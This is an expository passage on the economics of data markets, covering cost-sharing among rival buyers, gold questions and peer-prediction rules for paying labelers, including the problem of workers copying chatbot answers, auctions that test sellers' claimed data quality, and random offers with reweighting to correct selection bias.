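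A partial charge can work better than a full one when the harm depends on what both firms buy, as when two shops use the same customer list and compete for the same people. Suppose firm A loses $100,000 whenever both have the same list, while firm B loses $100,000 whenever they have different lists. A will keep switching lists to avoid B, and B will keep following. A charge of 50% stops this by making each firm bear half of the harm, or $50,000, whichever lists they choose. A charge of 100% makes each firm bear the other's harm, so the switching resumes, with B now avoiding A and A following. With accurate estimates, a 50% charge always produces at least one stable outcome, and its loss is at most half the maximum.

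The marketplace would have to estimate the harm for every pair of buyers, and firms that expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate it. More fundamentally, Hossain and Chen count only the buyers' gains and losses. A firm often hurts its rivals by offering customers something better or cheaper. Charging it for that harm would make competition more expensive, and the calculation would leave out the customers' loss.

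Letting sellers change their prices may not solve these problems either. In markets for ordinary goods, if buyers' utilities are linear, no seller wants to change its price when prices balance supply and demand. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026) shows that this is no longer true when the goods are non-rival.

### Would exclusivity or joint purchasing help?

If every source sells to only one buyer, the buyers have no shared payment to divide. Westenbroek and colleagues show that any equilibrium is then unique, and efficient given who buys from whom. If even one source sells to two buyers, there are again infinitely many equilibria.

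But exclusivity gives up the main advantage of data, that many buyers can use it. The total costs in the thermometer example compare as follows.

| Buyers | All share ten sources | Each has its own share of the ten sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $23.48 | $26.91 |
| 5 | $28.74 | $36.07 |

Sharing is cheaper even with the excess effort, because buyers with exclusive sources each get fewer readings and must pay for more accuracy per reading. Letting buyers use fewer sources lowers the costs, but sharing is still cheaper. Two buyers that share three sources have a total cost of $10.93, compared with $14.43 if each has two sources of its own. Ten sources can be divided among at most five buyers, because the payment rule requires at least two sources per buyer.

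Jones and Tonetti likewise argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that, across the whole economy, society may gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard theirs for fear that competitors will displace them. Exclusivity can be profitable for a firm even when it is wasteful overall. Founders say that exclusive access to a task environment sells for four to five times the ordinary rate, which some buyers can afford. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on task environments in a year.

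An exclusive buyer also has to trust the seller not to sell another copy later. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, argue that sellers cannot credibly promise to limit future sales, and that this weakens even a monopolist's market power. Subscriptions restore that power and preserve the seller's incentive to invest in quality, which can leave consumers better off. They suit data that needs regular updates, such as prices or weather, but are less useful for a fixed set of tasks, because a developer can keep using the tasks once it has a copy.

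Buyers who purchase jointly keep the advantage of sharing, and because they act as a single buyer, they can choose the optimal effort. In the thermometer example, this saves two buyers only 3 cents in total, but it saves eight buyers $3.63 and lets ten buyers reach a deal, which they can't do with separate contracts. Joint buyers can also agree in advance how to split the bill, which separate contracts leave open. Westenbroek and colleagues suggested using a trusted third party for joint purchasing, but did not work out how it would operate.

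The group still has to find out how much each member values accuracy, and members have a reason to understate it. If two buyers split the bill in proportion to the value they report, an honest buyer's share of the bill plus the cost of its errors comes to $11.72. A buyer that reports no value for accuracy but still receives the data pays nothing for it, and its errors cost it $5.00. The group could deny data to anyone who doesn't pay, but this would sometimes exclude a buyer with a small use for the data, and excluding that buyer would save no one any money.

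Joint purchasing also does little to remedy harm between rivals, because they all receive the same data. The stronger their rivalry, the less accuracy they will agree to buy together, and two firms would buy none if each lost whatever the other gained. Exclusivity would at least let each firm benefit from better data without helping the other.

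## How can labels be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

A buyer that cannot check every label can check a few or pay workers for agreeing with one another. The payment rules for numerical data depended on how far a source's figure was from a prediction. Labels such as "violent" and "clean" have no distance between them, so the buyer can only see whether two labels match. Paying for matches is cheap because nobody has to know the right answer, but workers can also give matching labels without looking at the task.

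### Gold questions

A gold question is a task that the buyer already knows the answer to and hides among ordinary tasks. Suppose a careful worker labels 90% of photographs correctly and a guesser 50%.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Careful worker passes | Guesser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 19% |
| 13 | 10 | 97% | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 2% |

Thirteen gold questions are enough to keep both kinds of mistake below 5%, however many photographs the worker labels. They make up about 1% of the work for someone who labels 1,000 photographs and about a third for someone who labels 40. Gold questions therefore take up a larger share of the total work when many people each label only a few photographs. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call such checks "very wasteful of effort" at the scale that good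 incentives require.

Someone trustworthy also has to supply the answers. If an expert charges $5 per answer, 13 new gold questions for each worker cost $65, while a worker who labels 1,000 photographs at 10 cents each earns only $100. Showing everyone the same 13 questions saves money but makes them easy to find. Suppose 600 workers label 500 ordinary photographs each, and three workers see each photograph. Two workers who compare their photographs will share all 13 gold questions but, on average, fewer than two ordinary photographs.

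*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few gold questions, workers can cooperate to identify them and then concentrate only on those. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes workers flagging questions that recur because the pool is small. One remedy it mentions is to generate gold questions with a program, which gives the buyer many more at little extra cost. This is easy for proofreading, where a program can insert spelling mistakes into a clean text, but hard for most tasks that need judgement.

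Testing workers only once, before they start, is even cheaper. But workers who know the test is over can put in less effort, a concern that Dasgupta and Ghosh credit to David Evans of the online university Udacity.

#### Workers who are careful most of the time

The table assumes that a worker is either careful or idle, but a worker who guesses only some of the time is harder to deal with. Suppose careful work costs a worker 5 cents more in effort per photograph than guessing, or $50 for 1,000 photographs, and the buyer offers a $60 bonus for getting at least 80 of 100 gold questions right. A worker who is careful throughout almost never fails, but one who guesses at every tenth photograph still passes about 96% of the time. Guessing saves this worker $5 of effort and costs about $2 in lost bonuses, so the worker comes out ahead by guessing. The buyer could raise the pass mark, but careful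 workers would then sometimes fail through bad luck.

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this problem in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They compare what the buyer gets with what it would get if it could dictate the worker's effort. With *n* gold questions, the gap shrinks in proportion to

1/√(*n* log *n*),

and in the worst case no bonus of this kind can make it shrink faster. Going from 100 gold questions to 1,000 therefore cuts the loss only to about a quarter. If workers' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially. But the more precise the test, the closer to the pass mark a worker can safely aim. The result assumes that workers dislike risk. In practice, Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

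A different payment rule can at least discourage guessing. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes rules that let workers skip questions. Suppose each right answer to a gold question multiplies the worker's total pay by 1.2, each skip multiplies it by 0.8, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if the worker is more than two-thirds sure, so someone with no idea does better to skip.

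### Why simple agreement is not enough

If nobody knows the right answers, the buyer could pay two workers whenever their labels match. However, both could get paid by always saying "yes", and workers who honestly report something rare are penalized. Suppose 10% of photographs are violent and workers are right 80% of the time. A worker who thinks a photograph is violent should expect a colleague to agree only 38% of the time, because violent photographs are rare and the worker may be mistaken. The worker would be paid more often, 62% of the time, for labeling the photograph "clean".

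In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called *peer prediction*. The buyer treats each label as a forecast of how likely a colleague is to say "violent". In the example, that probability is 38% if the worker sees violence and 22% if the worker sees none, so the buyer converts the label "violent" into a forecast of 38% and "clean" into a forecast of 22%. The buyer then pays the worker for the forecast's accuracy, using a scoring rule under which the true probability earns the most on average. The worker therefore does best by labeling honestly, as long as the colleague is honest too.

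This rule has two weaknesses. The first is that the buyer has to know the percentages before it has any data. The second is that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, but Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that it is typically not the one that pays best. Suppose half of the right answers are "yes", workers are again right 80% of the time, and the buyer pays $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. Two honest workers earn 78 cents each on average, while two who always say "yes" without looking at the items earn 90 cents each.

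### Agreement minus coincidence

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make that second strategy worthless when workers do many similar labeling tasks. Suppose Ann and Ben both label photograph 1, only Ann labels photograph 2, and only Ben labels photograph 3.

1. Each receives one point if their labels for photograph 1 match.
2. Each loses one point if Ann's label for photograph 2 matches Ben's label for photograph 3.

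The second step measures how often their labels match by coincidence, since the photographs are unrelated. Neither worker knows which photographs the buyer will use in each step. If half of the right answers are "yes", the average scores are as follows.

| What both workers do | Match on the same task | Match on different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
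| Always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy the same language model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The careful workers' labels match when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). The last row assumes the model answers "yes" half the time.

The model in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper has no chatbot, so the last row does not apply. Under the rule, honest, careful work is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any worker more. This holds even if workers differ in ability or treat some tasks differently from others. The buyer no longer has to know the percentages. If there is also some chance, however small, that a trustworthy person labels each task, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium.

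For two workers who are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, when a share *h* of the true answers is "yes", the average score is

2 × (2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*).

The last line of Dasgupta and Ghosh's derivation omits the factor of 2. The score is zero if either worker guesses, and small when one answer is rare. If careful work costs an extra 5 cents, each point must pay at least 28 cents when the two answers are equally common, and at least 77 cents when only 10% are "yes".

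Scores can also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that no worker owes money. At 28 cents a point, a careful worker earns about 33 cents per label and someone who always says "yes" earns 28. As with the thermometers, the buyer could add much less by paying for a large batch at once.

#### More than two possible labels

When there are several labels, workers can gain by not distinguishing between similar ones. Suppose graders rate essays as poor, fair or good, and two careful graders give each pair of ratings with the following probabilities.

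| | Second: poor | Second: fair | Second: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: poor** | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| **First: fair** | 12% | 15% | 3% |
| **First: good** | 3% | 3% | 34% |

Two graders' score is their match rate on the same essay minus their match rate on different essays. Honest graders match 64% of the time on the same essay and 34% on different ones, for a score of 0.30. If both report "poor" for every essay they judge poor or fair, they match 88% and 52% of the time, for a score of 0.36. The buyer then pays more for labels that no longer distinguish poor essays from fair ones.

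Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) show in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that the original rule is safe if seeing one label makes every other label less likely to come from a colleague. They tested this condition on 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

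Their own rule, *correlated agreement*, counts two labels as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. No other strategy earns more than honesty, and answering without looking always earns less. "Poor" and "fair" now match, so honest graders score 0.36, and they would score the same if they blurred the two ratings. The buyer may therefore still fail to learn which essays are fair. On about half of the questions in the course data, blurring any labels would have lowered the graders' score. With enough tasks, the buyer can use half of the reports to work out which labels match, then use the result to score the other half.

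### When workers share a cheap signal

Workers can defeat the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule by copying answers from a language model. The model's answers vary from task to task, as honest answers do, but every worker who asks about the same task can get the same answer. Two workers who copy the model earn nearly three times as much as two careful workers, regardless of how often the model is right.

Workers don't have to plan together to copy a model's answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, a lone copier among careful workers scores 0.24 per task, while the careful workers score 0.18 with one another, so honest work is no longer an equilibrium. If the model is right only 70% of the time and its errors are independent of the workers' errors, the lone copier scores only 0.12. But once more than about 14% of the other workers copy, copying scores higher than careful work, even before counting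 the effort it saves. Studies of crowd workers in 2023 estimated that about a third used a model on some writing tasks.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that the weakness is general. A rule that uses only workers' reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be related, cannot distinguish careful judgements from some other signal that workers share. For example, students who grade one another's essays could base the grade on length or spelling. If the other signal takes no effort to observe and agreement on it earns at least as much, every worker is better off reporting it.

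The theorem shows that such a setting exists for every rule, but not that workers always do better by using low-effort signals. In 2016 a buyer could reasonably hope that its workers had no good low-effort signal in common, though a chatbot now provides one for most text tasks.

#### Checking a few answers instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's solution is to compare a random share of the labels with answers from someone trustworthy and to pay a flat amount for the rest. Suppose a checked label earns a bonus *B* if it is right. Careful work costs *c* more than the best effortless alternative and raises accuracy from *b* to *a*. The buyer then has to check at least a share

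*c* / (*B* × (*a* − *b*))

of the labels. With a $5 bonus, an effort cost of 5 cents and careful workers who are right 80% of the time, it has to check 3.3% of labels if the alternative is guessing. If the alternative is a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, it has to check 10%. A larger bonus would reduce the number of checks but not the average amount paid in bonuses, which is 13 cents per label in the first case and 40 cents in the second.

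Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for every suitable rule they could find in the literature, a buyer who pays for agreement on the unchecked labels has to check more labels than one who pays a flat rate for them. In the example, if the buyer also applies the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule to unchecked labels, at 28 cents a point, it has to check about 24% of labels, instead of 10%, before careful work pays everyone better than copying. The buyer needs the extra checks because agreement pay rewards the copiers as a group, whereas with flat pay the buyer only has to persuade each worker separately.

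This seems to contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's remark that checking is wasteful, but they assumed that workers share no signal that they can observe with little effort, and they omitted the formal comparison. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that checks combined with a flat reward worked well over three years in a large class. They count only the checks, not the payments, which is reasonable when the reward is a course grade, but a buyer that pays cash would also have to count the 40 cents.

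### What people did in an experiment

Theory shows which equilibria exist, but not which one people will choose. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which one people choose, using about 2,000 workers on MTurk. Each player in a group secretly received either an M&M or a gummy bear from the same house, then claimed to a clown to have one or the other. One type of house gave out mostly M&Ms and the other mostly gummy bears, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. The clown paid each player based on how their claim compared with the others'. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds, and players could see earlier claims but could not talk to each other.

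| Payment rule | Average pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on one claim | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M) or $1.20 (gummy bear) | about 46% on "M&M" | 5% or fewer |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bear" | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, and switching pays more | none | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

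Under the first rule, the share of games in which everybody said "M&M" rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. The third and fourth rules largely stopped players from settling on a single claim but did not make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players appeared to answer roughly at random, perhaps because the rule was complicated. Other players played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, with no comparison of answers, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout.

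The result is a serious warning about rules that compare one task at a time, including the 2005 rule, which is a special case of those in the experiment. The experiment did not test the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, under which always saying "M&M" would earn nothing. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to say which sweet they had. Flat pay would probably do worse for real labelling, where careful work takes time. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, which a buyer is unlikely to tell its workers.

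Other evidence is more favourable to peer prediction. Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran *Swissnoise*, an opinion-poll platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which workers did not settle on uninformative answers, and note that it offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

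### Comparing whole datasets

A buyer can apply the same idea to datasets. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* pays each source according to how much its dataset and the other sources' data reveal about each other, a quantity known as *mutual information*. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a drug works and initially thinks the chances are even. One hospital's records, taken alone, would raise the probability to 90%. A second hospital's records would move it to either 80% or 20%. For each possible truth, the rule multiplies the two probabilities and divides by the initial one. It then adds up the results and takes the logarithm. If both hospitals' records favour the drug, the score is

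log(0.9 × 0.8 / 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.5) = log 1.48 ≈ 0.39.

If the second hospital's records support the opposite conclusion, the score is −0.65. The first hospital expects agreement 74% of the time, so reporting honestly earns it 0.12 on average. Submitting every record twice would make its evidence look stronger, raising the 90% to almost 99%, but would lower its average score to 0.11. Withholding all its records would earn it zero.

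The buyer doesn't need test data, but it needs a statistical model that turns any dataset into probabilities. The datasets must also have nothing in common except the fact the buyer wants to learn, so this rule too fails when sources share a chatbot's errors.

Some kinds of cheating may not reduce a source's payment. When the buyer estimates the average of normally distributed data whose variance it knows, the payment rule penalises duplicating or withholding records, but not necessarily changing their values. The rule also doesn't guarantee that more informative datasets earn more.

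Avoiding negative payments can reward sources for inventing data. Suppose the buyer rescales the scores so that the lowest possible score earns nothing and the highest earns $1,000. The honest hospital then earns $740 on average, while an impostor who invents records that favour the drug agrees with the second hospital half the time and earns $500. The buyer therefore has to verify who the sources are, since an impostor with ten accounts could collect ten payments.

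*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) lists a 2025 paper by Clinton and colleagues among the designs of this type. That paper uses the Cramér-von Mises comparison mentioned earlier, which checks, at every possible threshold, the share of values below the threshold in one source's data against the share in everyone else's. A source that invents data therefore has to imitate the whole distribution, not only the average.

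### When careful people disagree

Much of the labelling for chatbots has no right answer. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer trains its model to produce the kind of answers people prefer. Rewarding annotators for the finished model's quality is difficult because, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out, the developer trains the model on data from many people and other AI systems.

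They describe an annotator who pays attention to a share *θ* of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. If a share *s* of attentive people prefer the first answer, this annotator picks it with probability

*θs* + (1 − *θ*)/2.

When attentive people are evenly split, *s* and the whole expression both equal one half for any *θ*, so the pair can't be used to tell how careful the annotator was. The table shows how quickly the methods in this section weaken as opinions divide. It assumes that half of the pairs favour the first answer and that careful work again costs an extra 5 cents.

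| Careful people who share the majority view | Gold questions needed to tell careful annotators from guessers | Dasgupta-Ghosh score for two careful annotators | Smallest payment per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 0.32 | $0.16 |
| 75% | about 40 | 0.125 | $0.40 |
| 60% | about 270 | 0.02 | $2.50 |

When annotators agree 60% of the time, a careful annotator who is in the minority on many pairs looks much like someone clicking at random. Dismissing such annotators would also remove minority opinions that the developer may want its model to learn.

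Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and look like the ordinary ones. They use a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and select the pairs of answers on which it is most confident. Experts can then discard unsuitable pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

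An experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific compared realistic gold questions with traditional attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". The gap in accuracy on the remaining pairs between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one was larger when the checks were realistic gold questions. The experiment shows that such questions are better at identifying good annotators, but not how much a bonus based on them would improve anyone's work.

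Clear cases are also the easiest, so an annotator can get them right at a glance and then guess on pairs that need careful reading. When a reward model is confident about a pair, a chatbot probably labels it correctly, so the pair is unlikely to expose an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers. The planted mistakes that Yin, Su and Li proposed in 2026 have a similar limit here, because the buyer can plant only answers bad enough for nearly everyone to reject.

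Buyers can also compare annotators with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs*, a related 2025 study, develops a self-consistency check for preference annotators. In the simplest version of this kind of check, the buyer shows an annotator the same pair of answers twice, some time apart. Someone with settled but unusual tastes will choose the same answer both times, while a guesser will do so only half the time. The check works less well for a careful annotator who finds the two answers equally good, and an annotator who copies a chatbot may pass it easily.

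## How can a buyer choose among sellers who know their own costs and quality?

When data already exists, its quality is fixed, so the buyer has to pick the right seller. Only the sellers know how noisy their data is and what it costs them to provide. An ordinary auction would pick the cheapest seller, whose data may be too noisy to be good value.

### Scoring sellers by price and noise

Hu and colleagues propose an auction in which each seller names a price per sample, and the buyer multiplies that price by the noise variance of the seller's data. The seller with the lowest score wins. The score is proportional to what the buyer would pay to reach a given accuracy, because data with four times the variance requires four times as many samples.

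Suppose two sellers offer temperature readings. Seller A's readings cost it $1 each and have a noise variance of 4, while seller B's cost it $3 each and have a variance of 1. A buyer would need four of A's readings, at a total cost of $4, to match the precision of one of B's. If each seller sets its price equal to its cost, B wins with the lower score, 3 against A's 4.

The buyer then pays B the price at which B's score would have equalled the runner-up's, which is $4 a reading. B's price determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid. Asking for more than $3 could therefore only lose B a profitable sale, and asking for less could only win it an unprofitable one. As long as the buyer knows the variances, asking an honest price is a dominant strategy.

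The buyer also has to decide how many readings to order. If its errors cost it $40,000 times the variance of its estimate, then *n* readings with variance *V* at price *p* cost it a total of

40,000 × *V*/*n* + *p* × *n*.

This total is lowest when *n* is the square root of 40,000 × *V*/*p*. With B's variance of 1 and a price of $4, the buyer orders 100 readings. It pays $400 and loses another $400 to errors, so its total loss is $800. B makes a profit of $100.

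A buyer who knew B's cost could pay $3 a reading and reduce its total loss to about $693. Not knowing this cost adds $107 to the loss, but the extra loss shrinks when competition is close. If A's score were 3.1, the total loss would be about $704.

### Why the buyer cannot take claims on trust

A buyer who does not know the variances has to ask the sellers for them, and sellers have an incentive to understate theirs. The table shows the result if A claims a variance of 0.5 while B reports truthfully.

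| | Both honest, B wins | A claims 0.5 and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Price per reading | $4 | $6 |
| Readings ordered | 100 | 58 |
| Buyer's payment | $400 | $346 |
| Winner's profit | $100 | $289 |
| Buyer's loss from errors | $400 | $2,771 |
| Buyer's total loss | $800 | $3,118 |

The $346 depends only on B's score, so A receives the same amount for any winning claim. But the better A claims its data is, the fewer readings the buyer orders, so A does best by exaggerating as much as it can.

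### Testing the winner's data

Hu and colleagues add a test after delivery. The buyer measures the variance of the winner's data and cancels the contract if it is clearly higher than the seller claimed. The seller then receives no payment, even though it has already paid to provide the data.

Measured variance depends partly on luck, so the test has to be lenient. For example, the buyer could set the cutoff so that an honest seller passes 95% of the time. With 100 readings and normally distributed errors, a claim of 1 then passes if the measured variance is below about 1.25. A's claim of 0.5 would almost never pass, so A would spend $58 on readings and receive nothing. Honest B would pass 95% of the time and make an average profit of $80.

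A strict test, which rejects any measured variance above the claim, would penalize honest sellers. If B made an honest claim, it would fail about half the time and receive about $200 on average for readings that cost it $300. In general, an honest winner avoids a loss on average only if its chance of passing is at least its own score divided by the runner-up's. For B, that minimum is 75%. Under the strict test, B would do best to claim a variance of about 1.2 and supply about 20 extra readings to be safe, which would leave it a profit of about $15.

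How well the test works depends on the sample size. The next table shows the claim that earns B the most on average when B's true variance is 1, A is honest, and the buyer accepts no claim below 0.5.

| Cost of errors per unit of variance | Readings ordered if B is honest | B's best claim, lenient test | B's best claim, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 10 | 0.5 | none, B stays out |
| $40,000 | 100 | 1.00 | about 1.2 |
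| $4,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Ten readings give such a poor estimate of the variance that B can raise its average profit from $8 to about $12 by exaggerating. With 100 or more readings, exaggerating no longer raises B's profit.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As samples grow, a seller can do almost as well as possible, whatever the others report, by claiming a variance slightly above the truth and adding a small markup to its price for the risk of failing the test. For ordinary tests, both adjustments shrink at least as fast as

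√(log *n* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of samples. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 therefore divides this limit by about seven. The buyer's loss approaches what it would have been if the buyer had known every seller's quality from the start, although the buyer still pays the runner-up's price.

They also simulated an auction among ten sellers of image labels, using photographs that many people had labelled. Each seller reported how many independent judgements it had collected per image. This is hard to check by counting labels, because a seller can reuse labels or hire people who all make the same mistakes. Without a test, sellers gained by exaggerating as much as possible. With either test, the most profitable claim was much closer to the truth, and the lenient test achieved this with smaller samples than the strict one.

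#### What the test cannot do

The minimum claim in the table is essential because without it A could claim a variance of 0.009, and the buyer would order a single reading and pay $346 for it. One reading has no spread to measure, so the buyer could not disprove the claim. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that quality and all claims about it lie within a known range.

They also assume that the seller delivers its data unaltered. In the temperature example, a seller could move all its readings closer to their average, which would lower the measured variance without making the data more accurate. The buyer may also be tempted to cheat. In their main analysis, the buyer keeps the data even when the seller's claim fails the test, so a buyer who runs the test in private could reject good data and use it without paying. Someone both sides trust would have to run the test, or the seller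 would need a way to repeat it.

The auction chooses a single winner and treats quality as one number, which suits a buyer who wants to estimate one quantity. A developer that needs photographs from ten countries may do better with several sellers, but Hu and colleagues do not resolve that case. They also suggest that when sellers cannot judge what their data is worth to a particular buyer, a free sample before the auction might be more useful than the sellers' claims.

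### When cheap data comes from the wrong people

When a buyer purchases data from many individuals, those who ask for the least money may differ from everyone else. If they are healthier, for example, a buyer who uses their medical records to estimate how common an illness is would get the wrong answer. A test for noise would not reveal the problem, because healthy people's records may have low variance even though they don't represent the population the buyer wants to study.

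In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 9,000 would sell their medical records for $1. The other 1,000 want $100, often because they have something to hide. An illness affects 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 15% of the town. A buyer who offers everyone $1 gets 9,000 records and concludes that the rate is 10%. A buyer who offers $99 gets the same records and reaches the same wrong conclusion, but pays $891,000. If only healthy people would sell cheaply, the buyer would conclude that nobody was ill.

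Roth and Schoenebeck (2012) point out in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* that any fixed payment below the highest asking price gives a biased sample. Paying everyone that price would remove the bias, but would cost $1 million in the town.

People differ in how much they want for their data. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would want for data such as their posts and lists of friends, and gave them a financial incentive to answer honestly. About 20% wanted more than $100. Those who asked for less were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and they clicked on more advertisements.

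The prices listed in the offer also affected how much participants valued their data. Those who chose from prices between $0 and $50 valued it 37% to 53% lower than those who chose from prices between $50 and $100. People who already asked for less tended to be the most easily influenced, so a buyer that designs its offer to collect as much data as possible can make the bias worse. Choosing the design that minimised bias instead would have reduced it by an average of 46.5% and the amount of data by only 7.7%.

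### Buying at random and reweighting

A buyer can correct the bias without paying everyone the top price if each person has some known chance of ending up in the data. Roth and Schoenebeck draw each person's offer at random. In the town, the buyer could offer $100 to a random tenth of the people and $1 to the rest.

The buyer asks each person for the lowest price they would accept, then draws the offer and buys the record if the offer is at least that high. The answer does not affect the offer, so nobody can gain by lying. Someone who overstates their price may miss an offer they would have accepted, and someone who understates it may have to sell at a loss.

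People who want $1 always sell, while people who want $100 sell only a tenth of the time. The buyer therefore counts each record from the second group ten times. In general, it divides each person's value *z* by the probability *A* that it would buy from someone with that person's price, and its estimate for a population of *n* people is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *z*/*A* over all the records it bought.

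Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a person who appears a tenth of the time, and is counted ten times when they do, contributes their true value on average. The method works however prices and illness are related, so the buyer does not need to know the relationship.

| Offer | Records bought | Cost | Estimated illness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to everyone | 9,000 | $9,000 | 10% |
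| $99 to everyone | 9,000 | $891,000 | 10% |
| $100 to everyone | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 15% |
| Random offers, plain average | 9,100 | $108,100 | 10.5% |
| Random offers, reweighted | 9,100 | $108,100 | 15% |

The last two rows show averages over many draws. In a single draw, the reweighted estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, because only about 100 people represent the 1,000 who want $100.

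Most of the money, $90,000, goes to people who would have sold for $1, because the buyer cannot identify them when it makes the offer. Paying $100 each to 1,081 people picked at random is simpler, costs the same and also removes the bias. The simpler method's typical error is about 1 percentage point, so random offers do better here, but their advantage depends on prices varying widely and on some of the ill people being willing to sell cheaply.

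#### The best chances to offer

The buyer still has to choose the probabilities. A higher chance of buying expensive data reduces the noise from reweighting but uses up the budget sooner. Roth and Schoenebeck look for the probabilities that minimise the estimate's variance under the least favourable relationship between prices and data, but they approximate that variance. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, solve the problem exactly for a broad class of price distributions.

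Their rule gives all the cheapest sellers the same chance of selling. For sellers above some cost threshold, that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of an adjusted cost, so a seller with four times the adjusted cost of another is half as likely to sell. The rule adjusts costs because raising the chance of buying from expensive sellers also raises what the buyer must pay cheaper ones, as with the $90,000 above.

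In their example, a health authority wants to know the average weight of a population. Half the people would step on a scale for nothing, a quarter want $4 and a quarter want $8. The authority can spend $7 a person, and it posts two options:

- a certain purchase for $7.20;
- an 80% chance of a purchase for $8.

People who want no payment prefer the certain purchase. Those who want $4 gain $3.20 on average from either option, and the example assumes that they choose the certain one. Those who want $8 would lose money on the certain purchase, so they choose the second option, and the authority multiplies their weights by 1.25. Three-quarters of the people receive $7.20 and a fifth receive $8, for an average of exactly $7 a person. The authority can work out how to reweight each person from the option they choose, so it never has to ask for a price.

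Chen and colleagues extend the method to linear regression, such as predicting the severity of a disease from age and sex. The extension assumes that the price a person asks may depend on how ill they are, but not on their age or sex.

#### When the buyer does not know what people will ask

Both designs require the buyer to know in advance how prices are distributed, though not what price each person will ask. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) removes this requirement for a buyer who meets people one at a time in random order. The buyer needs to know only the highest price anyone could ask.

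For each new person, the buyer calculates the best probabilities as if the population were everyone it has met so far plus one person who asks for that highest price. It then asks the new person for a price and applies the probabilities. A person's answer affects only the offers made to later people, so honesty remains the best choice.

The buyer also plans to spend more per person early on, when it knows least about prices. The budget for each person is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people the buyer has met so far. With $100,000 for 10,000 people, the buyer budgets about $250 for the first person, $25 for the hundredth and $2.50 for the last.

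If the buyer asked the first few hundred people for their prices without buying anything, those people would have no reason to answer honestly, even though this might seem cheaper.

Chen and Zheng prove that the variance of the resulting estimate is at most about 16 times the variance that a buyer who knew all the prices could achieve, apart from extra terms that are usually small. The typical error can therefore be up to about four times as large. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they do not know whether a better one is possible.

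A buyer may also accept a little bias in return for less noise. If ten people in the town wanted $10,000 each, leaving them out could shift the estimated illness rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Buying from them with a tiny probability and giving their data a huge weight could cause a larger error. To get a narrow range that very probably contains the true value, the buyer should ignore data above some price and widen the range to allow for the data left out.

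### Where reweighting fails

All these methods assume that people cannot invent their data. The health authority brings its own scale, and *Take it or Leave it* (2012) gives the example of a surveyor who collects a blood sample. A buyer who relies on what people type into a form also faces the problems described in the previous section.

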